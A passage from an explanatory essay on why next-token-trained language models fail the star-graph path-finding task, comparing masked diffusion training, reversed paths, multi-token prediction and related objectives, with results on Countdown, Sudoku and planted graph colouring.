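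Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing makes those later tokens too easy. With the correct earlier nodes in its input, the network can predict 5 from 9 without using the goal. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The network learns the shortcut quickly, after which the later tokens add almost nothing to the loss and nearly all of it comes from the deciding token. A network that guesses evenly among $d$ arms has a loss of $\log d$ on that token. To reduce it further, the network must learn the whole chain of lookups from a single token per example.

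Learning the deciding token is hard because a partly correct chain of operations doesn't help. If the network can perform any of 10 simple operations at each step and the right answer takes four steps, there are $10^4$ possible chains. One wrong operation sends the search to an arbitrary node, so only the fully correct chain lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove more generally that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps, though they acknowledge that the proof needs some assumptions. For example, if the network tends to repeat the same operation at every step, it has only 10 chains to try.

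Predicting the later tokens could have helped the network learn the deciding token. To predict 5 without seeing 9, the network would have to find the edge into 3, which is also the first half of the work for the deciding token. But left-to-right training includes 9 in the input, so the network can skip this step.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training graphs, but on new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained left-to-right model. The last three columns show its results after changes to the training, which I describe below the table.

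| Arms | Nodes per arm | Left-to-right | Deciding token only | Reversed path | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Mamba, an architecture that uses a recurrent state instead of attention, also scored about $1/d$ on most of these graphs, so the failure is not limited to transformers.

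The models learned the lookups along each arm almost perfectly but did not learn which arm to choose, so their failures did not come from errors building up along the path. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 arms, which the models had trouble fitting even in training.

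Training on the deciding token alone does not help (fourth column), so the easy tokens do not seem to interfere with learning it. The deciding token is too difficult to learn by itself, and under teacher forcing, training on the easy tokens does not help the model learn it.

### Reversing the path or hiding it

In the reversed task, the model writes 3 5 9 4. The first token copies the goal, and each later token takes a single lookup. This leaves no deciding token, and GPT-2 Large solves nearly every graph. A small GPT trained from scratch does too, except on graphs with 20 arms.

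Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces every answer token in the input with the same dummy token, so the network has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On the graph with five arms, GPT-2 Large first learned to predict the nodes nearest the goal, then worked back to the deciding token, as one would expect if learning each node made the next one easier. But the small GPT solved only the smallest graph this way and Mamba solved none, mostly because they could not fit the training data.

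Teacherless training amounts to masked training with the masking rate fixed at 1, except that GPT-2 keeps its causal attention. So a network that only passes information forwards can learn the deciding token, at least on some graphs, once the correct answer is removed from its input.

### A task that reversal cannot solve

Reversal works on the star graph because all the branching is at one end. Ye and colleagues built a path-finding task without this feature, in which one distracting path meets the correct path at a varying position. The *planning distance* is the number of nodes the model has to look ahead to choose correctly where the paths meet. In their example, the path has reached node 7 and the goal is node 9. The model must look three nodes ahead to find that the next node is 5 and not 0. The task is symmetric, so a model that writes the path backwards faces the same kind of choice,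 except that a planning distance of 5 becomes 0 and a distance of 4 becomes 1.

The models were three-layer transformers with about 6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 examples of mixed distances. The left-to-right model solved distances 0 and 1, and the reversed model solved distances 4 and 5. Both were barely better than guessing at the other distances, so neither solved 2 or 3. Teacherless training did not fit the training data and produced paths that were not in the graph. The masked diffusion model solved every distance.

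More data helped the left-to-right models. They needed only 10,000 examples for the two easiest distances, but beyond those the number grew exponentially with distance. With the data fixed at 50,000 examples, larger networks did not help, and models with 85 million, 303 million and 1.5 billion parameters all failed on some distances. A fine-tuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters solved every distance. Its pretraining is at least as likely a reason as its size, since a pretrained model may already have learned something about following links.

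Ye and colleagues call the underlying problem *subgoal imbalance*, where a subgoal is one token of the answer. Some tokens can be far harder to learn than others, depending on which other tokens the model has as context. The hardest may need much more data or be infeasible to learn.

The masked model often gets some later nodes as context, which makes the prediction easier. Training on these easier versions evidently made the hard version easier to learn as well. Ye and colleagues measured the masked model's loss on a token at distance 3 when only the tokens to its left were visible, which is exactly the left-to-right subproblem. The loss was still well below that of the left-to-right model. Bidirectional attention may also have contributed to this difference.

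### Can left-to-right models learn the star graph?

Fairly small changes to the original star graph task are enough to make left-to-right models succeed. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, still describe the star graph as a task that next-token training fails to learn even with sufficient data, which is true of the original set-up.

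Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that a causal transformer can solve the task by writing a solution in a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. But when the edges were fully shuffled, the ordinary left-to-right model failed to learn the task in all 11 runs, each with a different random seed.

The next model processed the graph with bidirectional attention and generated the path from left to right, a combination that has not yet been tested on Sudoku. Bidirectional attention alone did not help. Frydenlund then added training examples that repeated a graph with a different goal, to stop the network from memorising accidental links between goals and graphs. After this addition, one of 11 runs succeeded on graphs with two arms, and three of 11 succeeded on graphs with three arms. Bidirectional attention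 can therefore help a model trained with teacher forcing, but not reliably.

Masked training did better, and attention again made a difference. With the same extra examples, a fully bidirectional masked model succeeded in all 11 runs on graphs with two arms and five of 11 on graphs with three. Another masked model had the same training, but its representation of the graph could not use information from the answer positions. It succeeded in only seven runs with two arms and one with three. Frydenlund also found that the masked models did as well filling in the whole path in one step as in several, so their success did not depend on a good decoding order.

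A follow-up returned to the ordinary causal network. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), the standard model still failed after 100 million examples, even on a graph with just nine nodes. The examples were freshly generated, so memorisation cannot explain the failure. Several changes made small graphs learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens in the training input
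- training the network to rank the future nodes of the path
- training on certain trees and testing on star graphs
- mixing arms of different lengths
- using any node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one

With the last change, the difficulty of the deciding token depends on the goal. If the goal in our example is 9, the deciding token is a copy of the goal. If the goal is 5, finding the token takes one lookup, and if the goal is 3, it takes two. The network can learn these cases in order of difficulty. Teacher forcing still supplies the correct earlier nodes, so the shortcut for the later tokens is as available as before. Frydenlund concludes that preventing the shortcut is unnecessary. The network needs training on smaller versions of the hard step, which the original task doesn't include.

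This changes Bachmann and Nagarajan's account more than it contradicts it. Hiding answer tokens is one of several ways to create smaller versions of the hard step. For example, predicting 5 without seeing 9 takes one fewer lookup than predicting 9.

The hard part seems to be following several edges without writing them down, so the word "planning" may be misleading. Frydenlund had some models write out the first and last node of every arm, in pairs, before giving the path. This requires following each arm to its end but not choosing between arms. The models learned to list the nodes on one side of the pairs but usually could not match them with the nodes on the other side, and only four of 80 runs solved the task.

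None of these methods worked well on graphs with more or longer arms. The set-up also matters a good deal. Varying the goal worked in only three of 20 runs when, as in the original experiments, the set of training graphs was fixed, the pool of node numbers was larger and the goal came after the graph.

### Including the graph in the loss

Trainin and colleagues left the task itself alone and only included the graph description in the loss. With up to 50 million examples, none repeated, their left-to-right models passed 95% accuracy in most settings. Models with the loss on the path alone did not converge on the same number of examples. (Masked models needed far fewer examples than either.)

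Trainin and colleagues leave open exactly why predicting a list of random, shuffled edges teaches the network anything, but the example suggests a reason. The list is 9,5 4,7 5,3 4,9 2,6 7,2. After the first five edges, the arm 4→9→5→3 is complete, and the pieces 4→7 and 2→6 are left over. Since both arms have four nodes, the last edge must be 7→2. To predict it, the network has to join edges into arms, as it must to predict the deciding token. Predicting edges elsewhere in the list would give it easier and harder versions of the same exercise, much as Frydenlund's varied goals do.

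These results help explain a plateau in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, their left-to-right model levelled off at about 20%, which is the score for picking an arm at random. A model gets this score when it has learned the lookups but not the deciding token. Causal networks can exceed it, since Trainin and colleagues' left-to-right models learned graphs of this size after a long plateau of their own. Whether a model gets past 20% depends on the training signal and the number of examples.

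The masked models of Wang and colleagues reached almost 100%, although some runs stalled, depending on the random seed. More surprisingly, Jigsaw, the bidirectional hybrid that solved nearly all their Sudokus, did about as badly on the star graph as the plain left-to-right model, because it writes each block from left to right. It solved the task when each block was a single token and so had no internal order. A bidirectional network is evidently not enough if the model still has to predict the deciding token before the nodes that determine it.

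### Adding future targets

Several newer objectives keep the causal network and left-to-right decoding but add information about later tokens to the training loss. In multi-token prediction, extra outputs at each position predict tokens further ahead. With one extra output, the network at node 4 must predict both the 9 and the 5 that follows, without being given the 9. After training, the model uses only its next-token output.

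*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two arms of five nodes. With 500,000 training examples, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The paper also tested a binary tree, where the path branches at every step and looking up the next edge never determines which branch to take. Next-token training now improved with more data, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. The extra targets therefore do more than block the shortcut, which agrees with Frydenlund's conclusion.

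Predicting exact tokens far ahead can be too hard to learn. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) replaces this task with ranking tokens by how soon they will next appear. An extra output scores every token in the vocabulary, and at node 4 the correct scores put 9 first, then 5, then 3. This method solved star graphs on which next-token prediction and two versions of multi-token prediction failed. Its ranking loss resembles the one Frydenlund used.

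*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training target inside the network. A transformer's final layer produces a vector at each position, called the hidden state, from which the model predicts the next token. A small second network is trained to predict the hidden state at node 9 from the hidden state at node 4 and the next token, 9, and then to continue in the same way for several more steps. The second network does not receive the list of edges, so the hidden state at node 4 must already contain the information about what follows 9.

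Teoh and colleagues tested this model on graphs with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five nodes, and seven arms of seven nodes. It solved close to 100% of the graphs of each shape with only 200,000 training examples, as in the original experiments. None of the other objectives they tested, including multi-token prediction, did this well on all three shapes. They discard the second network after training, and the transformer writes the path from left to right as usual.

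On the star graph, changing the training signal while keeping left-to-right decoding and causal attention raises accuracy from guessing to nearly perfect, so neither prevents a model from finding the deciding token. Attention still affects how easily a network learns the task, as Frydenlund's masked models show, and a flexible decoding order could also make the task easier.

Results on the other puzzles are less consistent. On 3-SAT, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% by training the model to predict seven tokens at a time instead of one. On Countdown, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Next-latent prediction raised Countdown accuracy more, from 33.1% to 58.7%, but Teoh and colleagues found that most of the remaining calculation errors were still in the final equation, as Ye and colleagues had found in their left-to-right model. Every equation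 in Countdown involves a choice, so a model trained better on one deciding token may still have several others to learn.

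## What each objective learns to do in path-finding

With enough data, left-to-right and masked models can both solve the original star graph. Trainin and colleagues compared how many examples each model needs and how it uses them. Both models are transformers with 12 blocks and about 21.5 million parameters, but they differ in attention as well as in training. Each run could use up to 50 million new graphs. A model counted as finished once it got more than 95% of complete paths right in ten consecutive evaluations. The team ran each setting with ten random seeds and set aside 20,000 graphs for testing.

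As the graphs grew, the number of examples that the left-to-right models needed rose steeply, while the number that the masked models needed rose much more slowly. Trainin and colleagues call the difference exponential. The exact rate is uncertain for large graphs because some left-to-right runs used all 50 million examples without finishing, including one on just two arms of ten nodes. Larger left-to-right networks learned faster than smaller ones, but masked networks still learned faster at every size tested.

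### Working back from the goal

The masked model fills in the path backwards. In the small star graph from earlier, the process looks like this:

```
edges: 9,5  4,7  5,3  4,9  2,6  7,2     start: 4     goal: 3

step 1    _ _ _ 3    copy the goal
step 2    4 _ _ 3    copy the start
step 3    4 _ 5 3    find the edge into 3
step 4    4 9 5 3    find the edge into 5
```

After step 2, predicting the third position takes one lookup and predicting the second takes two. A network that has learned only single lookups can be nearly certain that the third position is 5, but it has to split its probability between 9 and 7 for the second. The decoding program fills whichever position has the highest-scoring prediction, so it fills in the 5. Predicting the 9 then also takes only one lookup.

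The training loss does not favor this order, since random masking weights every order equally. The order comes from the decoding rule and from which subproblems the network has learned well. Trainin and colleagues recorded the step at which the network filled each position across the 20,000 test graphs, and found that it filled them steadily from the goal to the start.

The model needs these intermediate nodes on long paths. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, it got 99.96% of the nodes right when it filled one position per step, 99.57% with two, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. With eight, its accuracy in the middle of the path was about 4%, hardly better than picking one of the graph's 39 nodes at random. All four settings used the same trained network, so the whole drop comes from decoding. Frydenlund's masked models did as well in one step as in several, but on much smaller graphs,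 where there are fewer lookups to do at once.

### Three control tasks

If the task is hard for left-to-right models because of the long chain of lookups, the gap should disappear when both models need chains of the same length. Trainin and colleagues tested this with three changes to the task. The table shows the longest chain each model needs in the small example.

| Task | What the model writes | Left-to-right | Masked |
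|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 9 5 3 | 2 lookups | 1 lookup |
| Reversed path | 3 5 9 4 | 1 lookup | 1 lookup |
| First step only | 9 | 2 lookups | 2 lookups |
| First step given | 5 3, after 4 9 | 1 lookup | 1 lookup |

In all three variants, the two models needed about the same number of examples. The masked model's advantage disappeared both when the left-to-right model no longer had to choose an arm and when the masked model had no easier position to fill first.

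The first-step-only task helps with the question of attention, which the Sudoku comparisons left open. The masked model still has bidirectional attention there, and can still combine information from the whole list of edges at every position. If that were enough to make the star graph cheap to learn, the masked model should have needed fewer examples on this task too. So on the star graph, bidirectional attention alone does not explain the gap. (It may still help a model to use the later nodes once they are in place.)

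The control does not separate the effects of training from those of decoding, though. Asking for the 9 alone prevents the model from filling in the 5 first, but it also removes the 5 from training, where finding it would have been practice for finding the 9. One could separate the two effects by making a masked model trained on full paths fill in the second position before the third. If it still chose the correct arm, training would have taught it the longer chain, and the reverse order would be helpful but not necessary.

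### One jump or two

The training curves also differ. The masked model's accuracy on complete paths rises to nearly 100% in a single jump. The left-to-right model's accuracy jumps at the same point in training, then plateaus for a long time before jumping again. Trainin and colleagues interpret the shared jump as the moment when both models learn single lookups. The masked model needs only these lookups, while the left-to-right model still has to learn to chain them.

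The accuracy at each position of the path fits this. Both models soon learn to copy the start and the goal. The masked model then learns the remaining nodes one after another, beginning at the goal end, while the left-to-right model improves on all the middle nodes together. This simultaneous improvement is partly due to the task, since a model that picks the wrong arm gets every middle node wrong, and learning one token therefore improves them all.

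The curves show that the network learns single lookups before long chains, but not that it builds the chains out of lookups. One could test this by training a left-to-right model on the first-step-given task and then switching it to the original task. If the network does build chains from lookups, the plateau should be shorter.

Giving extra weight to the tokens that a left-to-right model predicts badly does not seem to be enough for it to learn path-finding. When Ye and colleagues tried this on their path-finding task, the model's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at planning distances of two to five, about the same as guessing.

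### What the networks represent

Trainin and colleagues also looked at the hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. They used principal component analysis to project the vectors for the nodes in the edge list onto the two directions in which they vary most. In the left-to-right model, nodes at the same distance from the centre stayed close together deep into the network, while clusters of the same node number soon broke up. In the masked model, the node-number clusters lasted much longer and the separation by distance faded.

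This fits the two strategies. Finding the edge into 5 means matching one 5 with another, so a masked model needs to track node numbers. A left-to-right model has to work out how edges connect over longer distances.

Two-dimensional pictures can mislead, so the team also calculated a score from the full vectors. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed it as a way to compare a set of clusters with known classes. Here the classes $C$ are distances from the centre and the clusters $K$ are groups of similar vectors. The score combines two quantities:

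$$\text{homogeneity} = 1-\frac{H(C\mid K)}{H(C)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1-\frac{H(K\mid C)}{H(K)}.$$

The entropy $H(C)$ measures how uncertain a node's distance is, and $H(C\mid K)$ is the uncertainty left once we know the node's cluster. Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains nodes of only one distance. Completeness is 1 if all nodes of the same distance are in the same cluster. The V-measure is their harmonic mean, $2hc/(h+c)$, where $h$ is homogeneity and $c$ is completeness.

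In the example graph, leaving out the centre, nodes 7 and 9 are at distance 1, nodes 2 and 5 at distance 2, and nodes 6 and 3 at distance 3. Four ways of clustering them give these scores:

| Clusters | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| {7, 9} {2, 5} {6, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {7, 9, 2} {5, 6, 3} | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| each node on its own | 1 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| {7, 2, 6} {9, 5, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

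The third row shows a weakness of the measure. Putting every node in its own cluster gives no information about which nodes share a distance, yet it scores 0.76. Scores are therefore comparable between models only if the models have similar numbers of clusters.

The left-to-right transformer scored clearly higher than the masked model, whose score stayed low in every layer. Mamba, a recurrent architecture that also generates from left to right, had a stronger distance signal than the masked model throughout. It learned more smoothly than the left-to-right transformer but still needed more examples than the masked model.

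However, the left-to-right model cannot solve the task with a map of distances alone. Nodes 7 and 9 are both at distance 1, so their distances do not help the model choose between them. It needs to know which arm each node is on, and the clustering by arm, in the last row, scores 0.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) suggests another possibility. It found that in transformers trained on graph search, each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and the layers repeatedly merge these sets. In the example, node 9 would store 5 and 3 while node 7 stored 2 and 6, so the network could choose node 9 when the goal is 3. Nodes at the same distance can reach the same number of other nodes, so such a network might well show clusters by distance too. The distance map could also come from learning to predict the edge list, which was part of the training loss.

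These analyses are correlational, so they show what information the vectors contain but not whether the network uses it. An intervention would test this by changing the information and checking whether the answer changes. For the left-to-right model, one could replace a node's vector with one from another graph where the node is at the same distance but on a different arm. If the model's first step then changed, the model would be relying on something other than distance. A simpler test for the masked model would be to let it fill in the 5 and then replace that with a 2. If the model relies on the neighbouring node, it should continue with 7, the node before 2.

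*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports interventions of this kind on a left-to-right model with six layers and one attention head per layer. The model learned to write the path from the root of a 16-node binary tree to a given leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

In the researchers' account, the network's first layer joins the two nodes of each edge at one position. The network copies the goal to the position where it will predict the next node, and each later layer moves one edge up the tree from there. Layer 4, for example, should write the node three edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between two trees that have the same node in that place. The researchers swapped outputs between such trees and recovered close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five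 edges, the most that six layers can cover when the first does not climb.

For longer paths, the network also works out pieces of the path at positions that it no longer needs for anything else, such as commas, and then joins the pieces. Overwriting these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five edges and a large effect beyond that. (The analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards.)

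So a left-to-right model can work backwards from the goal too, and it does so inside the network before writing anything. Bachmann and Nagarajan had this simple solution in mind when they designed the star graph. Ordinary next-token training was enough here, probably because the leaves are at different depths and the tree keeps branching, so training includes short chains as well as long ones.

Huang and colleagues found signs of the same strategy in left-to-right models trained to predict two tokens at a time. On a graph with two arms of three nodes, the first layer of a small network attended to the goal, and the second layer found the edge into it. Ordinary next-token training did not produce this pattern. They also proved, for a simplified network, how predicting a second token helps. The output for that token reads from the first layer and has to predict the goal, so the first layer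 gets a direct training signal to attend to the goal before the second layer has learned anything useful. A standard eight-layer network showed similar attention patterns on graphs with five arms of five nodes.

The number of layers doesn't have to be the obstacle either. Trainin and colleagues' model has 12 blocks, so if it used the first to join up the edges and each of the others to follow one edge, it could follow 11. Arms of ten nodes require only eight lookups, but a left-to-right run on such graphs still failed to finish. Arms of 20 nodes require 18, which is possible if the network joins pieces of the path. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which each extra layer doubles the distance that a transformer can check before a move, but the difficulty is learning such a procedure from the examples.

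### Runs that miss the reverse route

Masked training does not guarantee that a network finds the easy route. Wang and colleagues ran masked training eight times, changing only the random seed, and some runs stalled.

Scatter, another model from the same experiments, divides the path into blocks and works on all of them in parallel, from left to right within each block. In the example, the path starts at 67 and ends at 72, and two runs of Scatter both fill in these nodes first. The successful run then puts 9 just before 72 and works back to the correct path, 67 26 51 9 72. The failed run guesses the first step, putting 82 after 67, and ends up with 67 82 54 5 72, which is not a path in the graph.

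Wang and colleagues think some runs never discover the reverse orders because random masking spreads training over many orders, and only the reverse ones give a strong signal. They tried hiding nodes near the start more often, which leaves more of the goal side visible. This sped up training at first, but ordinary masking had caught up by 200,000 steps and reached a higher final accuracy. More practice on the reverse orders was evidently not enough to make training reliable.

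The masked models of Trainin and colleagues learned more consistently than those of Wang and colleagues. They trained on a new graph every time, while Wang and colleagues' models trained on a set of 800,000 graphs. The two groups also differed in whether the loss included the edge list. Either difference could have contributed to the more consistent learning.

The block experiments show how easily a restriction on the order can remove the advantage. Jigsaw, which writes each block from left to right, failed with blocks of four nodes, sometimes succeeded with blocks of two and reached nearly 100% with single-node blocks. Counting lookups explains this well. Suppose that the blocks start at the first node of the path 67 26 51 9 72:

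| Block size | Blocks | Hardest prediction | Lookups from known nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 26 51 9 / 72 | 26, before 51 and 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 67 26 / 51 9 / 72 | 51, before 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 67 / 26 / 51 / 9 / 72 | any middle node | 1 |

With blocks of four, Jigsaw faces the same chain as a plain left-to-right model, even though its network is bidirectional. Wang and colleagues also tested the opposite arrangement, which fills the blocks from left to right but can fill the positions within each block in any order, and it solved the task. Because the goal is in the input, it can fill in 9, then 51, then 26 within a block of four.

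Longer paths can break the chain of lookups back from the goal, even when the model can fill each block in any order. Trainin and colleagues made a masked model generate the path along ten-node arms in two blocks of five. It filled the first block forwards and the second mostly backwards from the goal. The last node of the first block is five edges from the goal, so the model cannot find it with a single lookup. Starting from the centre, the model has only two nodes to choose between, and it can then follow the chosen arm one edge at a time. Trainin and colleagues describe the order of filling in this test but not the accuracy, which would show whether the model chose the right arm or only guessed.

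### Whether masked models learn to look ahead

Trainin and colleagues conclude that the masked models found an efficient shortcut around lookahead rather than really learning it, which does not prove that they plan better. Two results support this conclusion. Masked models learned the long chain no faster than left-to-right models on the first-step-only task, and performance collapsed when the model had to fill eight positions at once.

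But the masked models do seem to learn some lookahead. When they filled four or eight positions per step, they also began to fill in nodes from the front, which Trainin and colleagues interpret as a weak ability to look further ahead. The masked model of Ye and colleagues had a fairly low loss on a hard choice when only the earlier tokens were visible, which also suggests some lookahead.

It is also slightly unfair to call the reverse route a "shortcut", because working back from the goal gives the right answer on every star graph, while the shortcut that teacher forcing allows leaves the deciding token unsolved. Brinkmann and colleagues' left-to-right model uses the same backward method. The main difference is that the masked model can write down each node it finds and use it in the next step, while the left-to-right model must keep intermediate results in its hidden states.

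A more serious worry is that the star graph has an easy direction, and other tasks may not. Trainin and colleagues therefore built a two-sided star, with a choice near each end and a given node in the middle. A small version could look like this:

```
correct path:    1 → 2 → 3 → 5 → 7 → 8 → 9
false exit:      2 → 4 → 6
false entry:     10 → 11 → 8

start: 1     middle: 5     goal: 9
```

The solver has to choose between nodes 3 and 4 at node 2 when going forwards, and between nodes 7 and 11 at node 8 when going backwards. Starting from node 5 involves no choice, because only node 3 leads into it and only node 7 follows it. The masked model learned to solve these graphs, again from comparatively few examples, and its decoding spread from the middle towards both ends. It can evidently find an easy starting point other than the goal. But the two-sided star still has an easy starting point,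 so it does not test what happens when every position requires a longer chain.

The symmetric task of Ye and colleagues looks like a better test, because reversing the path does not solve it and the input gives no middle node. One of their examples, with the shuffled edges joined into paths, is:

```
start: 8     goal: 3

correct path:        8 → 2 → 0 → 11 → 5 → 3
distracting path:    6 → 2 → 10 → 4 → 1 → 9
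```

The paths cross at node 2, where a solver working forwards has to choose between 0 and 10, and one working backwards has to choose between 8 and 6. A solver working from both ends never has to choose, because the only edge out of 8 leads to 2, and single lookups from the goal lead back to 5, 11 and 0, completing the path. This reverses the layout of the two-sided star, since the easy steps are at the ends and meet in the middle.

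The masked model's success on this task therefore does not show that it has mastered lookahead either. A record of its decoding order, like the one Trainin and colleagues made, would show whether it works inwards from both ends. The amount of data it needed is consistent with working inwards, since both it and the teacherless model needed slightly more examples when the crossing was near an end of the path than near the middle. If a model works inwards on a six-node path, the longest chain of lookups is four when the crossing is at either end, and only two when it is near the middle. Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a middle position has more nearby tokens to help with the prediction.

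A stricter test would be the two-sided star without the middle node in the input. In the small version, a model could still get from 1 to 2 and from 9 back to 8 by single lookups, but then it would face a choice on both sides. With longer arms, it would have to follow several edges before it could fill in anything else. Trainin and colleagues leave open whether masked models keep an advantage when there is no easy place to start.

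## Which fill-in problems random masking makes learnable and which stay intractable

Random masking gives a network many subproblems that left-to-right training never includes. Ye and colleagues argue that these extra subproblems help the network learn the hard ones, but Kim and colleagues, writing about the same training loss, argue that some of the extra subproblems are too hard for any efficient method to solve.

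### Easier versions of a hard token

The symmetric path-finding task of Ye and colleagues shows where the easier versions come from. Its answers list the edges of the path, so the path 8→2→0→11→5→3 looks like this:

```
8,2/2,0/0,11/11,5/5,3
```

The hard token is the first 0, because the correct path and the distracting path cross at node 2. Every node between the start and the goal appears twice, so the difficulty of predicting this 0 depends on which later tokens the mask leaves visible. (The goal, 3, is always in the input.)

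| Visible later tokens | What the prediction takes | Share of the token's weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| the second 0 | copying it | 1/2 |
| no 0, but an 11 or a 5 | one or two lookups | 1/3 |
| none of these | three lookups back from the goal | 1/6 |

If each node number is one token, the shares follow from the masked loss. At masking rate $\lambda$, the second 0 is visible with probability $1-\lambda$, which averages 1/2 over all rates. The mask hides all five helpful tokens (0, 11, 11, 5 and 5) with probability $\lambda^5$, which averages 1/6.

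Ye and colleagues call each partly hidden copy of a solution a *view*, and argue that practice on easier views carries over to harder ones. They measured the masked model's loss on a token at planning distance 3 under 1,000 random masks. The loss fell as more of the answer became visible, and on average it was lower than the left-to-right model's. That average is weak evidence, since up to half of it may reflect copying. As noted earlier, the masked model's loss was also lower when only the left-hand tokens were visible, which is stronger evidence.

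The masked model did not succeed by training on the hard version more often than the left-to-right model. The masked model trained for 1,200 passes through 50,000 examples, and about one random mask in seven hides the first 0 together with all five helpful tokens. If every example had this layout, the masked model would have encountered the hard version about 8.6 million times, compared with 10 million times for the left-to-right model in its 200 passes.

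Bidirectional attention could still explain part of the difference. Training the same bidirectional network only on masks that leave exactly the left-hand tokens visible would test this. Frydenlund came close to this test with a network that read the star graph in both directions but was trained on the path with teacher forcing. It rarely learned the task, which favours the easier views as the explanation.

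### Giving hard tokens more weight

Variety has a price, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge: a masked model rarely meets the same subproblem twice. For a given target in a 21-token answer, there are 184,756 ways to hide ten of the other 20 tokens. To use the training time better, they multiply each token's cost $u=-\log p$ by a weight that depends on how badly the network predicts the token:

$$v = \alpha\,(1-e^{-u})^{\beta} = \alpha\,(1-p)^{\beta}.$$

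The two forms are equal because $e^{-u}$ is $p$, the probability of the correct token. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=2$, an easy and a hard token compare as follows.

| Probability of the correct token | Cost $u$ | Weight $v$ | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.0025 | 0.00026 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.2025 | 0.466 |

Without the weight, the hard token costs about 22 times as much as the easy one. With it, the ratio is about 1,770.

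The next table gives the accuracy of the 85-million-parameter model on four-number Countdown. The first column lists the setting for a separate weight that depends on the masking rate and is the same for every token in an example. "Standard" corresponds to the factor $1/\lambda$.

| Weight for masking rate | Token weight | Random order | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 82.1% | 87.3% |
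| standard | none | 83.1% | 88.5% |
| standard | α = 0.25, β = 1 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| standard | α = 1, β = 1 | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| standard | α = 0.25, β = 2 | 82.4% | 87.9% |
| linear | none | 79.6% | 87.0% |
| linear | α = 0.25, β = 1 | 83.2% | 88.0% |
| linear | α = 1, β = 1 | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| linear | α = 0.25, β = 2 | 85.6% | 91.5% |

The token weight usually helps, by up to 7 points with random-order decoding and up to 4.5 with the confidence rule, but it makes the model slightly worse with the standard rate weight and $\beta=2$. Some of these differences may be noise. $\alpha$ scales every token's loss equally, so it cannot change which tokens get priority, yet raising it from 0.25 to 1 lowers one confidence-rule score by 1.1 points and raises another by 2.4. Ye and colleagues repeated their runs but don't report the spread for these figures.

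The same weight did not help left-to-right models on path-finding. This would be expected if the benefit comes from the easier views, because the weight makes a hard token count for more but does not supply an easier version of it.

The formula also carries a risk, because it gives a low-probability token the same high weight whether the network has not learned it yet or nothing in the visible context makes it predictable.

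### Predictions that are easy in one direction only

Masking can turn an easy prediction into one that nobody knows how to make efficiently. Suppose each training sequence is a random string followed by its cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute from the string but practically impossible to reverse. A left-to-right model only has to compute the hash from the string, while a masked model sometimes has to recover the string from the hash.

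Kim and colleagues mention this example but find it too contrived, since real data are rarely hashes and the difficulty arises only for particular masks. They wanted ordinary-looking data for which typical masks are hard to fill in, so they defined *latents-and-observations* distributions. The latents are hidden values drawn independently at random. The observations are computed from the latents, possibly with some randomness, by functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

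Here is a small case with four latents, each one of five colours. Each observation compares two latents and is 1 if their colours differ and 0 if they are the same. (The full construction has every pair in both orders.)

```
latents          a  b  c  d              2 4 2 5
observations     ab ac ad bc bd cd       1 0 1 1 1 1
```

A model that writes the latents first cannot predict the colours, so the best it can do is give each colour a probability of 1/5, which is simple to learn. Each observation then takes only one comparison of two visible tokens.

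When masking hides all the colours and most of the comparisons, someone who knows only that a differs from b and d has to find colours that fit those comparisons. With thousands of latents this becomes graph colouring, where each latent is a node and an edge joins two nodes that must have different colours. Computer scientists call this a *planted* problem, because the colouring came first and the constraints were chosen to agree with it.

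The difficulty of recovering the planted colouring depends on the graph's average degree, which is the average number of edges per node. Kim and colleagues give two thresholds for five colours, based on the theory in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009).

| Average degree | Can the colouring be recovered? |
|---|---|
| below about 13.23 | no, because the graph is statistically indistinguishable from one with no planted colouring |
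| about 13.23 to 16 | partly, by trying all colourings, but no efficient method is known |
| above 16 | yes, efficiently |
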